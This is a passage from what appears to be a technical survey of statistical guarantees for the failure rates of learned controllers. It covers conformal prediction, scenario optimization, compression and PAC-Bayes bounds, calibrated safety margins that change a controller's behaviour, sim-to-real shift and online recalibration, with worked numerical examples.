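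O'Sullivan and colleagues also derive a scenario bound from conformal prediction. Their score measures how badly the design violates a scenario's constraint, and they recompute the design with the new scenario included, as in full conformal prediction. For a fully supported problem and ε = d/(N+1), the prediction set is the set of scenarios under which the original design works. The marginal guarantee then gives an average violation probability of d/(N+1).

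Full conformal prediction has no training-conditional guarantee for arbitrary algorithms, but convex scenario problems have one because at most d data points can determine the solution.

*Bridging Conformal Prediction and Scenario Optimization* (Calafiore, 2026) extends the argument to discarded scenarios. The design can fail on a new scenario only if, with that scenario added to the data set, the algorithm would discard it or it would help determine the design. With r discarded scenarios and d design parameters, the average violation probability is therefore at most (r+d)/(N+1), which is 2.0% for r = 10, d = 10 and N = 1000.

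The result does not require convexity, but it does require that removing any scenario that is neither discarded nor decisive leaves the design unchanged. Removal in batches satisfies this condition, but greedy removal may not, because a scenario that the algorithm keeps can still influence which others it drops. Calafiore stresses that the bound holds on average over data sets and does not give the sharper guarantee for a single data set.

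The same paper shows how to use a union bound to divide a risk budget among several thresholds. Calafiore calibrated error margins for a four-step prediction on 120 examples, dividing a total budget of 22% in three different ways. A planner then chose the largest input that the margins allowed. When later steps received more of the risk, the average input was 0.349 and the output exceeded its limit in 1.7% of runs. When later steps received less, the average input was 0.237 and the output exceeded its limit in 0.25% of runs. Under every division, the prediction errors fell outside the margins in only about 6% of cases on average.

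### Identical sets and an uneven comparison

Dietrich and colleagues apply the connection to reachable sets, which contain the states that a system may occupy at a given time. They start with a fixed ellipsoid and adjust its size. If conformal prediction and scenario optimization leave out the same number of samples, the same sample determines the size in both, so the sets are identical.

However, Dietrich and colleagues' formula for matching the two methods is not usable. It combines the ordinary conformal position, which leaves out about a fraction E of the samples, with the smaller number that scenario theory permits for the same E. For 1000 samples at 95% confidence, its only solution is E = 0.017%, which is too small for a finite conformal threshold. They report that solving their equations jointly was numerically unstable. Fixing r and using the binomial formula for both methods gives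 the equality at any sample size.

Their case study instead compares the methods at the same nominal 5%, with δ = 10⁻⁹, on the Duffing oscillator. With 72,347 samples, scenario optimization discarded 3,231, and the two methods produced almost the same set. With 1,047 samples, scenario optimization discarded only six. The conformal adjustment reduced the volume of the ellipsoid by 3.2, and the scenario adjustment reduced it by 0.2.

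Dietrich and colleagues conclude that conformal prediction needs more data, but the two sets in their smaller test carry different guarantees. The conformal set, whose threshold has 51 samples above it, covers 95% of new states only on average. The scenario set covers 95% with confidence 1−10⁻⁹. With either method, the exact binomial calculation allows 15 samples above the threshold for this stronger guarantee. Dietrich and colleagues discarded six for the scenario set because they used a simpler approximate formula.

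Their practical advice is mostly sound. They recommend a held-out test for a tight bound with few assumptions, and scenario optimization when the same data must produce both the set and its guarantee. They see conformal prediction as useful for correcting a poor initial set. But they prefer one-variable scenario optimization to conformal prediction because it needs fewer samples, and that preference rests on the uneven comparison.

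### Compression: counting the data that shape a design

A neural controller may have a million weights, so a bound based on the number of parameters d is useless here. Without convexity, the number of support constraints may also exceed d. Compression theory replaces d in the bound with the number of data points needed to rebuild the design. The idea goes back to Littlestone and Warmuth, and Margellos, Prandini and Lygeros connected it to scenario problems in *On the connection between compression learning and scenario based optimization* (2014).

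A *compression function* selects a subset of the data that is enough for the training algorithm to reproduce the final design. The strongest bounds also require *preference*, which means that deleting any unselected data never changes the selection.

*Compression, Generalization and Learning* (Campi and Garatti, 2023) bounds the probability that a new data point would change the selection. This also bounds the failure probability if the count includes the failures, so s is defined as the size of T plus the number of other scenarios on which the design fails. For example, a design that depends on eight scenarios and fails on three others has s = 11.

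Paccagnan and Tirlea (2026), in *Preferent Compression Bounds Are Tight*, give a short proof of the bound. After rearrangement, the certified failure probability E is the solution of

N·E · P(Bin(N, E) = s) = δ · P(Bin(N, E) > s).

The engineer does not have to fix s in advance, because the proof adds up the error probabilities over all possible values of s. This loosens the bound only modestly, as the figures for N = 1000 and 95% confidence show.

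| Count | Fresh test with this many failures | Compression bound with s equal to this count |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30% | 0.45% |
| 5 | 1.05% | 1.40% |
| 10 | 1.69% | 2.17% |
| 50 | 6.3% | 7.3% |

The compression bound can be tighter than the classical one even for convex problems. If only four walks determine the ten-parameter margin, it gives 1.24% instead of 1.57%. If ten do, it gives a looser 2.17%, so the engineer should choose between the bounds before seeing the result, or divide δ between them.

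Paccagnan and Tirlea prove that preference alone is not enough to lower this bound uniformly over s. They construct data and a selection rule for which the probability that the bound fails comes arbitrarily close to δ. A different bound could still be lower for some values of s and higher for others. Garatti and Campi (2026), in *Learning by Compression*, prove that one exists whose margin above s/N is of order 1/√N for every s, the same rate as for estimating the probability of a fixed event. The older bound's margin can be larger by a factor of order √(ln N). Garatti and Campi also show that no valid bound of this kind can fall below s/N when δ is less than one half.

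Engineers should solve the equation numerically, because an explicit formula for the older bound gives 6.1% for s = 10, nearly three times the exact value.

### Turning a learned controller into a compression scheme

Most training algorithms for neural networks do not have the preference property. Paccagnan, Marks and colleagues (2025), in *Pick-to-Learn for Systems and Control*, describe a loop that gives it to any of them:

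1. Start with an initial controller that does not depend on the N scenarios.
2. Replay the current controller under every scenario that is not yet in the training list.
3. If it passes them all, stop. Otherwise, add the scenario that it handles worst and retrain on the list.
4. Repeat from step 2. The length of the list at the end is s.

The controller trains only on the scenarios in the list, but all N influence which ones are added to it. If the loop ends with ten of 1000 wind records in the list, the controller works under the other 990, and its certified failure probability is 2.17%. The argument holds for any number of weights, whether or not training finds the best possible network.

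The loop may retrain the network many times, which is a burden for large models. A bigger problem for safety is that a difficult task may need a long list. If the controller needs 200 of the 1000 scenarios before it passes the rest, the bound exceeds 20%, even if the true failure probability is far lower. A good initial controller shortens the list, so Pick-to-Learn suits fine-tuning better than training from scratch.

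### PAC-Bayes: paying for distance from a prior

PAC-Bayes theory certifies a probability distribution over controllers. Before seeing the data, the engineer chooses a *prior* distribution P₀, for example a random spread of network weights around their starting values. Training then produces a *posterior* distribution P, which favours controllers that did well on the N scenarios. For each run, the engineer draws a controller from P.

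Let Ĉ be the average failure rate of such controllers on the training scenarios and C their average failure rate on new ones. A standard form of the bound states that, with probability at least 1−δ over the data,

kl(Ĉ ‖ C) ≤ [KL(P ‖ P₀) + ln(2√N/δ)] / N

for every P at once. Here kl(p ‖ q) = p ln(p/q) + (1−p) ln((1−p)/(1−q)) measures how far apart two failure rates are. The certified rate is the largest C that satisfies the inequality. Because the bound covers every posterior, the engineer can use the data to search for the P with the lowest certified rate.

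The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(P ‖ P₀) is the penalty for using the data. If the prior gives M controllers equal probability and the posterior puts all its probability on one of them, the divergence is ln M. The penalty in the Bonferroni correction similarly grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates. If both distributions are normal with the same standard deviation σ for each weight, the divergence is the squared distance between their means divided by 2σ². Shifting the means of 10,000 weights by 0.1σ each therefore gives a divergence of 50.

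With N = 1000, an observed failure rate of 0.5% and 95% confidence, the PAC-Bayes bound on the true failure rate is 1.9% if the posterior equals the prior. The bound rises to 3.1% when the divergence between posterior and prior is 10, 7.3% when it is 50 and 12% when it is 100. A fresh test with the same observed failure rate gives a bound of 1.05%.

In *PAC-Bayes Control*, Majumdar, Farid and Sonar (2018) applied the theory to robots that encounter new environments. Their training set is a list of environments, such as obstacle fields or objects, in which they can evaluate any policy. They choose the posterior by minimising the bound, so the divergence penalises complicated policies during training.

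| Task | Training data | Certified average failure rate | Measured on hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ground robot avoiding obstacles, in simulation | 1000 environments | 12.1% | none |
| Arm grasping objects, in simulation | 2000 objects | 29.4% | none |
| Parrot Swing drone avoiding obstacles | 1000 simulated environments | 11.4% | 2 failures in 20 flights |

The drone's measured failure rate of 10% is close to the certificate but is a weak test of it, because two failures in 20 flights give a Clopper–Pearson upper bound of 28%. The certificate is for simulated environments, so the flights also tested the simulator's accuracy.

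The certified rates are higher than those from a good fresh test. They also apply to an average over controllers, so a single controller drawn from P may fail much more often. Paccagnan and colleagues count this among the method's main drawbacks, since engineers usually want to certify one fixed controller.

A better prior reduces the penalty in the bound for moving the posterior away from the prior. *Stronger Generalization Guarantees for Robot Learning* (2021) gets a prior from generative models, built from other data or from assumptions about the task, when real environments are few. Many applications train the prior on part of the data, which brings back the split that PAC-Bayes is meant to avoid. If further training then barely moves the posterior, a bound computed from the failure count on the remaining data is tighter. With 500 remaining scenarios and no failures, the PAC-Bayes bound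 on the failure rate is 1.35% at best, while the Clopper–Pearson bound is 0.60%.

PAC-Bayes can also work alongside other guarantees. *Learning Provably Robust Motion Planners Using Funnel Libraries* (2021) certifies performance in new environments for every disturbance in a given set, so only the environments need to be random.

The review *Ergodic Control and Controlled Diffusion for Robot Learning* (2026) stresses that whether a guarantee is meaningful depends on how the data were generated. If a policy determines where its next training environment is collected, the environments are not independent draws, so the standard bound no longer applies.

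### Choosing a method when data are scarce

The table compares the best bounds available from 1000 independent scenarios at 95% confidence, assuming no failures in the data each method uses for its certificate.

| Method | What raises the bound | Certified failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Hold out half for testing | failures among the 500 test scenarios | 0.60% |
| Convex scenario design, one parameter | parameters and discarded scenarios | 0.30% |
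| Convex scenario design, ten parameters | the same | 1.57% |
| Compression, ten scenarios in the list | scenarios needed to rebuild the design | 2.17% |
| PAC-Bayes, divergence of 10 | distance from the prior and training failures | 1.70% |

Holding out half the data looks strong in the table because the bound shown is for a controller that passes every test, but a controller trained on less data may fail some. Five failures in the 500 test scenarios would raise the bound to 2.1%, about the same as the bound from compression with ten scenarios.

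Scenario optimization is the best choice when the engineer can write the design as a convex problem with few variables. This is sometimes possible for safety margins, ellipsoids around predicted states and simple feedback gains. The design should then use every scenario, because each one improves both the solution and the certificate.

The engineer should first ask whether a neural controller needs all the data for training. If training on half of it would work nearly as well, a held-out test gives a tighter bound with less work. Pick-to-Learn is worth trying when training on half the data would clearly make the controller worse and a small set of difficult scenarios is enough to train it. PAC-Bayes needs a good prior from an independent source and a system that can accept a randomly drawn controller.

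On hardware, it is usually hard to replay the same conditions with a new policy. Grasping is an exception, since a robot can try the same object again and dropping it does little harm. A drone cannot fly through the same gust twice, so its engineer needs either a simulator that replays recorded wind or new flights for testing.

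## When deployment differs from the calibration runs

Every certificate so far covers only new runs that come from the same process as the calibration runs. If the process is different in deployment, the failure rate can be much higher than the certified bound, even when the certificate is correct. Adding a calibrated safety margin changes the controller, and so changes the states the machine visits. A controller that calibrates itself during a run relies on measurements that depend on one another and may be out of date. The simulator or test site may also differ from the place where the machine will work.

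### A margin that changes how the car drives

*Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* gives a good example, in which a simulated car has to overtake a slower one without hitting an oncoming car or leaving the road. Its ordinary controller drives forward and makes no attempt to avoid the other cars. A learned value function predicts how safe the car would stay if a learned safe policy took over, and a filter switches to that policy when the predicted safety gets too low.

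The calibration set contains 10,000 states, each from a different run. Each state's score is how much the value function overestimates the safety that the safe policy achieves from that state. The filter uses the conformal threshold at ε = 0.06 as a margin, handing control to the safe policy once the predicted safety falls to the threshold or below. But the calibration runs used a filter with no margin, which switched only when the prediction reached zero.

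The experiment used five filters that differed only in the random starting weights of their networks, with 50 trials for each.

| Filter | Calibrated margin | Trials with a violation |
|---|---|---|
| None | none | 46% |
| Member 3 | 0.87 | 2% |
| Member 4 | 1.04 | 4% |
| Member 5 | 1.16 | 6% |
| Member 1 | 1.61 | 8% |
| Member 2 | 2.37 | 22% |

Every filter was better than none, but the filters with larger margins had more violations. This may be partly because a large margin results from an inaccurate value function, so member 2 was probably the worst filter to begin with.

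Another reason the paper proposes is that the safe policy learned from runs in which it took over at the last moment. A wide margin makes it take over while the car is still far from the other cars and the road's edge, in states that were rare in its training. This fits the finding that lowering ε, which widens the margin, did not steadily reduce a filter's violations. The paper also cites the small number of trials. Chance could easily explain the differences among members 1, 4 and 5, but it is unlikely to explain the gap between 2% and 22%, because the 95% upper limit for the best filter is 9.1% and the 95% lower limit for the worst is about 12.8%.

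These figures don't contradict the conformal guarantee, which concerns one state drawn from a run of the uncalibrated filter. It covers neither all the states in a run of up to 200 steps nor the new filter.

The paper's remedy is to freeze the filter and its margin, run it from fresh starting states and certify it from those runs. Its formula for this is the disputed one from Lin and Bansal, so the engineer should report the Clopper–Pearson bound instead. The test works whatever the cause of the violations. For member 2, 11 failures in 50 trials give an upper bound of about 34% on the failure rate, which is high enough to reject the filter.

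### A margin that makes a safe robot crash

Fresh tests are necessary because adding the calibrated margin can make a safe system unsafe. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues construct a system that is safe in every calibration run but unsafe in every run after the engineer adds the margin.

A robot starts at a random distance x between 0 and 1 from a wall. The learned model predicts that a command u moves the robot away from the wall at speed u. The command actually moves it towards the wall, at speed (1+x)u. The model's error is therefore (2+x) times the size of the command, so stronger commands produce larger errors.

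During calibration the controller always commands −0.3, so the robot moves away from the wall and every run is safe. Over two seconds, the model error stays below 1.34 in exactly 90% of runs, so the engineer uses 1.34 as the margin in a control barrier function. With the paper's settings, the barrier condition requires u + 0.5x ≥ 1.34. The new controller therefore commands at least 0.84 from every starting position, and the robot hits the wall in less than 0.83 seconds. The model error now exceeds 2.5 in every run.

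More calibration data would not help, because 1.34 is already the exact 90% quantile. The example is artificial, since few models get the direction of motion wrong, but the circularity is general, because the margin determines the controller, which determines the errors, which in turn determine the margin. The power-grid study had the same problem, since its calibration scenarios ran with the margin switched off.

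### Changing the margin in steps

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues handle the circularity by enlarging the error bound to absorb the effect of each change. Their method needs a number κ such that changing the margin by some amount changes the largest model error in any run by at most κ times that amount. Each update has four steps:

1. Run the current controller, which has margin r, from fresh starting states and record the largest model error in each run.
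2. Compute the training-conditional threshold q of these errors.
3. Find the smallest new margin r′ that satisfies r′ ≥ q + κ|r′ − r|.
4. Build the next controller with margin r′, and repeat.

Suppose κ = 0.3 and the current margin is 1. If the threshold is 1.2, the new margin is 1.286. The new margin exceeds the threshold by 0.086, which is 0.3 times the 0.286 change in the margin, so it covers any growth in the error that the change could cause. If the threshold is 0.8, the margin falls only to 0.846.

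With confidence 1−δ, the error then stays within r′ in at least a fraction 1−ε of the next controller's runs. The engineer knows this before running that controller, whereas a test on fresh runs requires running it first. This matters on hardware, where a new controller's first runs may be the dangerous ones.

The assumptions are demanding. The starting states must always come from the same distribution, and everything after the start of a run must be deterministic. The controller must always be able to satisfy the tightened constraint. The true dynamics, the model and the controller must all be Lipschitz continuous, meaning that a change in their inputs changes their outputs by at most a known multiple of that change. An engineer can calculate κ from these multiples, but the result grows exponentially with the length of the run. An engineer can also estimate the sensitivity from data, but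 this somewhat lowers the confidence.

The simple formula for the new margin requires κ < 1, and the proof that the margins converge requires κ < 1/3. Two of the three case studies used values above 1/3 (0.6 and 0.8).

The confidence also applies to each update separately, so keeping the total error probability at 5% over twenty updates means setting δ = 0.0025 for each.

In the main case study, a simulated robot crosses a maze of 17 round obstacles. Each of the 20 updates used 200 calibration runs and 500 separate evaluation runs, with a target of 90%. The table shows the final controllers.

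| How the engineer sets the margin | Final margin | Runs with the error inside the margin | Safe runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No margin | 0 | 0% | 26.2% |
| Calibrate once | 2.25 | 66.8% | 100% |
| Recalibrate each time, without the extra term | 2.34 | 87.2% | 100% |
| Stepwise update, κ = 0.3 | 2.38 | 99.8% | 100% |

The paper's formula sets each threshold at the 198th smallest of 200 scores, which would cover 98.5% of new runs on average if the controller stayed the same. Calibrating only once covered far fewer runs because the controller changed. A margin only 6% wider than the one from that calibration covered almost every run, so the errors must be tightly bunched.

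Despite the misses, the robot stayed safe in all 500 runs with each of the three margins. As in the power-grid study, counting failures gives the tighter bound. Each controller's failure rate is at most 0.6% with 95% confidence, while the error bound allows 10%.

The effect varied widely in the other case studies. For an inverted pendulum, a margin calibrated once still covered 98% of runs. A simulated drone with a margin calibrated once kept stopping in front of obstacles and got stuck, and the sharp changes of speed increased the model error. The stepwise method found a margin that let the drone reach its goal.

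If new runs of the final controller are easy and safe to collect, the engineer can count failures and doesn't need κ. The stepwise method is for cases where even the first runs need a guarantee.

### Calibrating during a run

Conditions can also change within a run, for example when the wind picks up around a drone. *Neural Barriers* (Pan, Catellani et al., 2026) presents a controller that keeps learning and recalibrating in flight. A neural network predicts how disturbances affect the motion, and its recent prediction errors determine the margin in a control barrier function. Each score is the prediction error at one time step, and newer scores get more weight.

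Successive errors within one flight are not exchangeable. A gust that starts now is absent from the last second of data and then affects many steps in a row. Giving old errors less weight helps the margin adjust to changing conditions, but it doesn't make the data exchangeable. The general guarantee for such weights subtracts a penalty that depends on how far the data are from exchangeable. Pan and colleagues state the guarantee without that penalty.

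In simulation, the bound was supposed to contain the true disturbance 60% of the time, a low target chosen because wider bounds made the controller too cautious at the start. Even so, coverage began below the target and took about 1000 samples, or ten seconds, to reach it. Pan and colleagues recommend collecting enough data before training the first model, so something else has to keep the drone safe in the meantime.

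Averaged over whole runs, the online controller's coverage was between 57% and 67%, and no simulated run hit an obstacle. As in the maze, an error that exceeds its bound often does no harm. But the bound in these runs relied on an approximate measurement of the disturbance. A second version uses Lipschitz assumptions instead and is far more cautious. With one obstacle and a disturbance that varied over time, it kept the robot 2.62 metres from the obstacle's surface on average, compared with 0.36 metres for the approximate version.

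The hardware test used a 38-gram drone that flew figures of eight for 150 seconds in a wind of 7.6 metres per second. It had to stay at least a metre from the centres of two obstacles. The target was now 90%, and the calibration set held only the last 120 errors, about one second of data. Four versions of the controller spent between 0.38% and 1.43% of the time closer than a metre, or 0.6 to 2.1 seconds per flight. Older adaptive controllers spent 53% of the time that close.

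That is a large improvement, but it is in the share of time, not the probability of failure. A safety certificate would count any flight that broke the limit as a failure. Each version flew five times and broke the limit in at least one flight, so the Clopper–Pearson upper bound on its failure probability is at least 66%.

### What online conformal methods guarantee

Online conformal prediction has a guarantee that needs no exchangeability at all. Liang, Ren and Chen (2026), in *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction*, describe the standard rule, which Gibbs and Candès proposed in 2021. After each step the method checks whether the score exceeded the threshold q, and updates it:

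new q = q + η × (1 − ε) after a miss, and q − η × ε otherwise.

Here η is a fixed step size. The threshold rises sharply after a miss and drifts down slowly between misses.

The guarantee follows from adding up these movements. After T steps with M misses, the threshold has moved by η(M − εT) in total. If all scores lie between 0 and B, the threshold can't wander off: above B there are no misses, so it falls, and below 0 every step is a miss, so it rises. It therefore stays within a range of width B + η, and

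|M/T − ε| ≤ (B + η)/(ηT).

With errors of up to 1 metre, η = 5 centimetres and ε = 0.05, the miss rate over 1000 steps is within 2.1 percentage points of 5%. This holds for any sequence of scores in that range, even one that an adversary chose.

The guarantee is so general because it is weak. Liang and colleagues point out that prediction sets can satisfy it while ignoring the data. A method that includes every possible outcome in its prediction set for nineteen steps, includes none on the twentieth, and repeats this cycle would have a long-run miss rate of exactly 5%.

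Real methods are more sensible, but the guarantee still allows the misses to occur together at the worst moment. If a delivery robot crosses a road for three minutes of every hour, its error bound could fail during every crossing and still hold 95% of the time. The rule also widens the margin only after a miss, and that miss may cause a collision. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues note that adaptive methods generally do not give probabilistic guarantees for control.

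Liang and colleagues use a stronger criterion, the sum over time of the gaps between the target coverage and the actual coverage given past data. Their algorithm updates its calibration set when the data distribution seems to have drifted. They prove that, when the score function is fitted on separate data, this sum grows at the slowest rate any method can achieve, up to a logarithmic factor.

This theory allows the distribution to change but requires the data points to be independent, so it doesn't apply to the time steps of a single run. It would suit a fleet of robots better, with one score per complete run, because the runs could be roughly independent even as the weather, floors and traffic change over the months.

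### From the simulator to the real machine

A finished controller can pass a valid simulation test and still fail more often on the street than it did in simulation. If the engineer can bound the difference between the two settings, they can correct the certificate with a simple rule.

The *total-variation distance* between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event. A failed run is one such event, so if the distributions of simulated and real runs are 0.02 apart, the real failure probability is at most the simulated one plus 0.02. In the running example, the certified failure rate rises from 1.05% to 3.05%. The confidence level stays the same because the correction involves no further sampling.

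A distance of 0.02 is hard to achieve for a whole run, because small differences accumulate. Even if the simulator's distribution for the next state is always within 0.0001 of the real one, the distance over 200 steps can reach 200 × 0.0001 = 0.02. The measure can also be far too strict. If neither system is random after the start and the simulator's friction is slightly wrong, the simulated and real trajectories may never coincide. The distance is then 1, although both systems might fail equally often.

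Vincent and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing only the costs. For every cost level, they subtract the share of real runs at or below that level from the share of simulated runs at or below it. The largest difference is the shift α, so only a shift towards higher real costs counts. With pass-or-fail outcomes, α limits how much higher the real failure probability can be than the simulated one.

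To correct the bound on the failure probability, the engineer adds α to the Clopper–Pearson bound. To bound a quantile of cost, the engineer raises the target quantile by α. For example, suppose α = 0.02 and the engineer wants 95% confidence that at least 95% of real runs will stay below a cost threshold. The threshold must then hold for 97% of runs from the simulator, so with 1000 simulated runs it moves from the 962nd-lowest cost to the 980th.

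Vincent and colleagues derive a formula showing that a shift of only 0.005, if ignored, can lower the confidence in the 962nd score from over 95% to about 84%, and a shift of 0.02 can lower it to about 6%. More simulation makes this worse, since a more precise bound leaves less room for error. They advise against using a deliberately loose bound as protection, and recommend stating α and adding it explicitly.

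Experiments in two MuJoCo environments tested the theory by changing the spread of the starting states. For the simulated Half Cheetah robot, the actual confidence was always at least as high as the formula predicted. For the four-legged Ant, bounds with tolerances of 0, 0.05, 0.10 and 0.15 each kept their stated confidence whenever the true shift was within their tolerance. The true shift was easy to measure because both "reality" and the "simulator" were simulations. The paper acknowledges that specifying α may be challenging for a real robot.

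### Reweighting the calibration runs

Sometimes deployment changes only the distribution of inputs, such as starting states or floor types, and the distribution of outcomes for any given input stays the same. This is called *covariate shift*. Weighted conformal prediction, which Tibshirani and colleagues introduced in 2019, corrects for it by giving more weight to calibration runs whose conditions are more common in deployment than in calibration.

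Suppose 100 of the 1000 runs in the running example took place on wet floors, and four of the five collisions happened there. In deployment, 30% of floors will be wet instead of 10%. A wet run gets a weight of 0.3/0.1 = 3, and a dry run gets 0.7/0.9 = 0.78. To set a threshold, the engineer adds up the weights in order of increasing score until they reach a share 1−ε of the total. The total includes the new run's own weight, just as the ordinary method uses N+1 instead of N. The weighted failure rate is (4 × 3 + 0.78)/1000, or about 1.3%, up from 0.5%.

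The resulting guarantee is marginal, and it requires the exact ratio between the new and old probabilities. Pournaderi and Xiang (2024), in *Training-Conditional Coverage Bounds under Covariate Shift*, extend it to a single calibration set. If the ratio is never larger than B, the miss rate of split conformal prediction with N calibration runs is at most

ε + (√(2B ln(4/δ)) + 3C) × √(B/N),

except with probability δ. The constant C is positive but unspecified, so nobody can put this formula in a certificate. Even with C set to zero, B = 3, N = 1000 and 95% confidence, it adds 28 percentage points to the miss rate. Reducing that to one point would take about 790,000 runs. For full conformal prediction and jackknife+, the paper needs strong further assumptions, including a very strict form of stability.

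When there are only a few distinct conditions, counting failures separately for each works much better. At 97.5% confidence each, the Clopper–Pearson bounds are 9.9% for wet floors (four failures in 100 runs) and 0.62% for dry floors (one in 900). Both bounds hold with at least 95% confidence, so the failure probability in deployment is at most 0.3 × 9.9% + 0.7 × 0.62%, or 3.4%. Most of this comes from the small number of wet runs, so the engineer should run further tests on wet floors.

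Neither method can help with a condition that never occurred in calibration. If none of the 1000 floors was icy, no weight can show how the robot behaves on ice.

### Which shifts can be measured

A change in the mix of conditions is the easiest to estimate, because the engineer doesn't need to run the controller. Weather records or a survey of customers' floors can show how often floors are wet. The engineer still has to assume that the recorded conditions include everything that affects the failure rate. If wet floors at the customer's site are also oily, the failure rate measured on clean wet floors doesn't apply.

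Measuring the gap between simulation and reality takes many hardware runs. By the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, showing with 95% confidence that the shift α in the cost distribution is at most 0.02 takes about 3,700 hardware runs, even if the observed costs match the simulated ones perfectly. Yet 99 hardware runs without a failure would certify a failure probability of at most 3% without a simulator. An engineer who can do only a few dozen hardware runs has to either assume a value for α or estimate average performance from matched pairs of real and simulated runs, as SureSim does.

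The total-variation distance is even harder to bound, because no finite sample of continuous data can show that it is below 1 without further assumptions. The real distribution might consist of a trillion separate points scattered in the same pattern as the simulated one. A sample of any practical size would look like one from the simulator, although the distance between the two distributions would be 1. A figure such as 0.02 for the distance between whole runs is therefore always an assumption, and the engineer has to defend it with knowledge of the physics. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues make a similar criticism of methods that protect against every distribution within a given distance, because the user has to know that distance.

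No data collected before deployment can measure changes that happen afterwards, such as worn tyres or drivers who learn to cut in front of a cautious car. The engineer can monitor for them by using the betting method for sequential tests in reverse. To detect a true failure rate of 3% when the certified rate is 1%, the engineer starts with a capital of 1, multiplies it by 3 after every failed run and by 0.97/0.99 after every successful one, and raises an alarm if it reaches 20. If the chance of failure never exceeds 1%, the probability of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%. If the rate is 3% from the start, the alarm comes after roughly 250 runs on average, including seven or eight failures.
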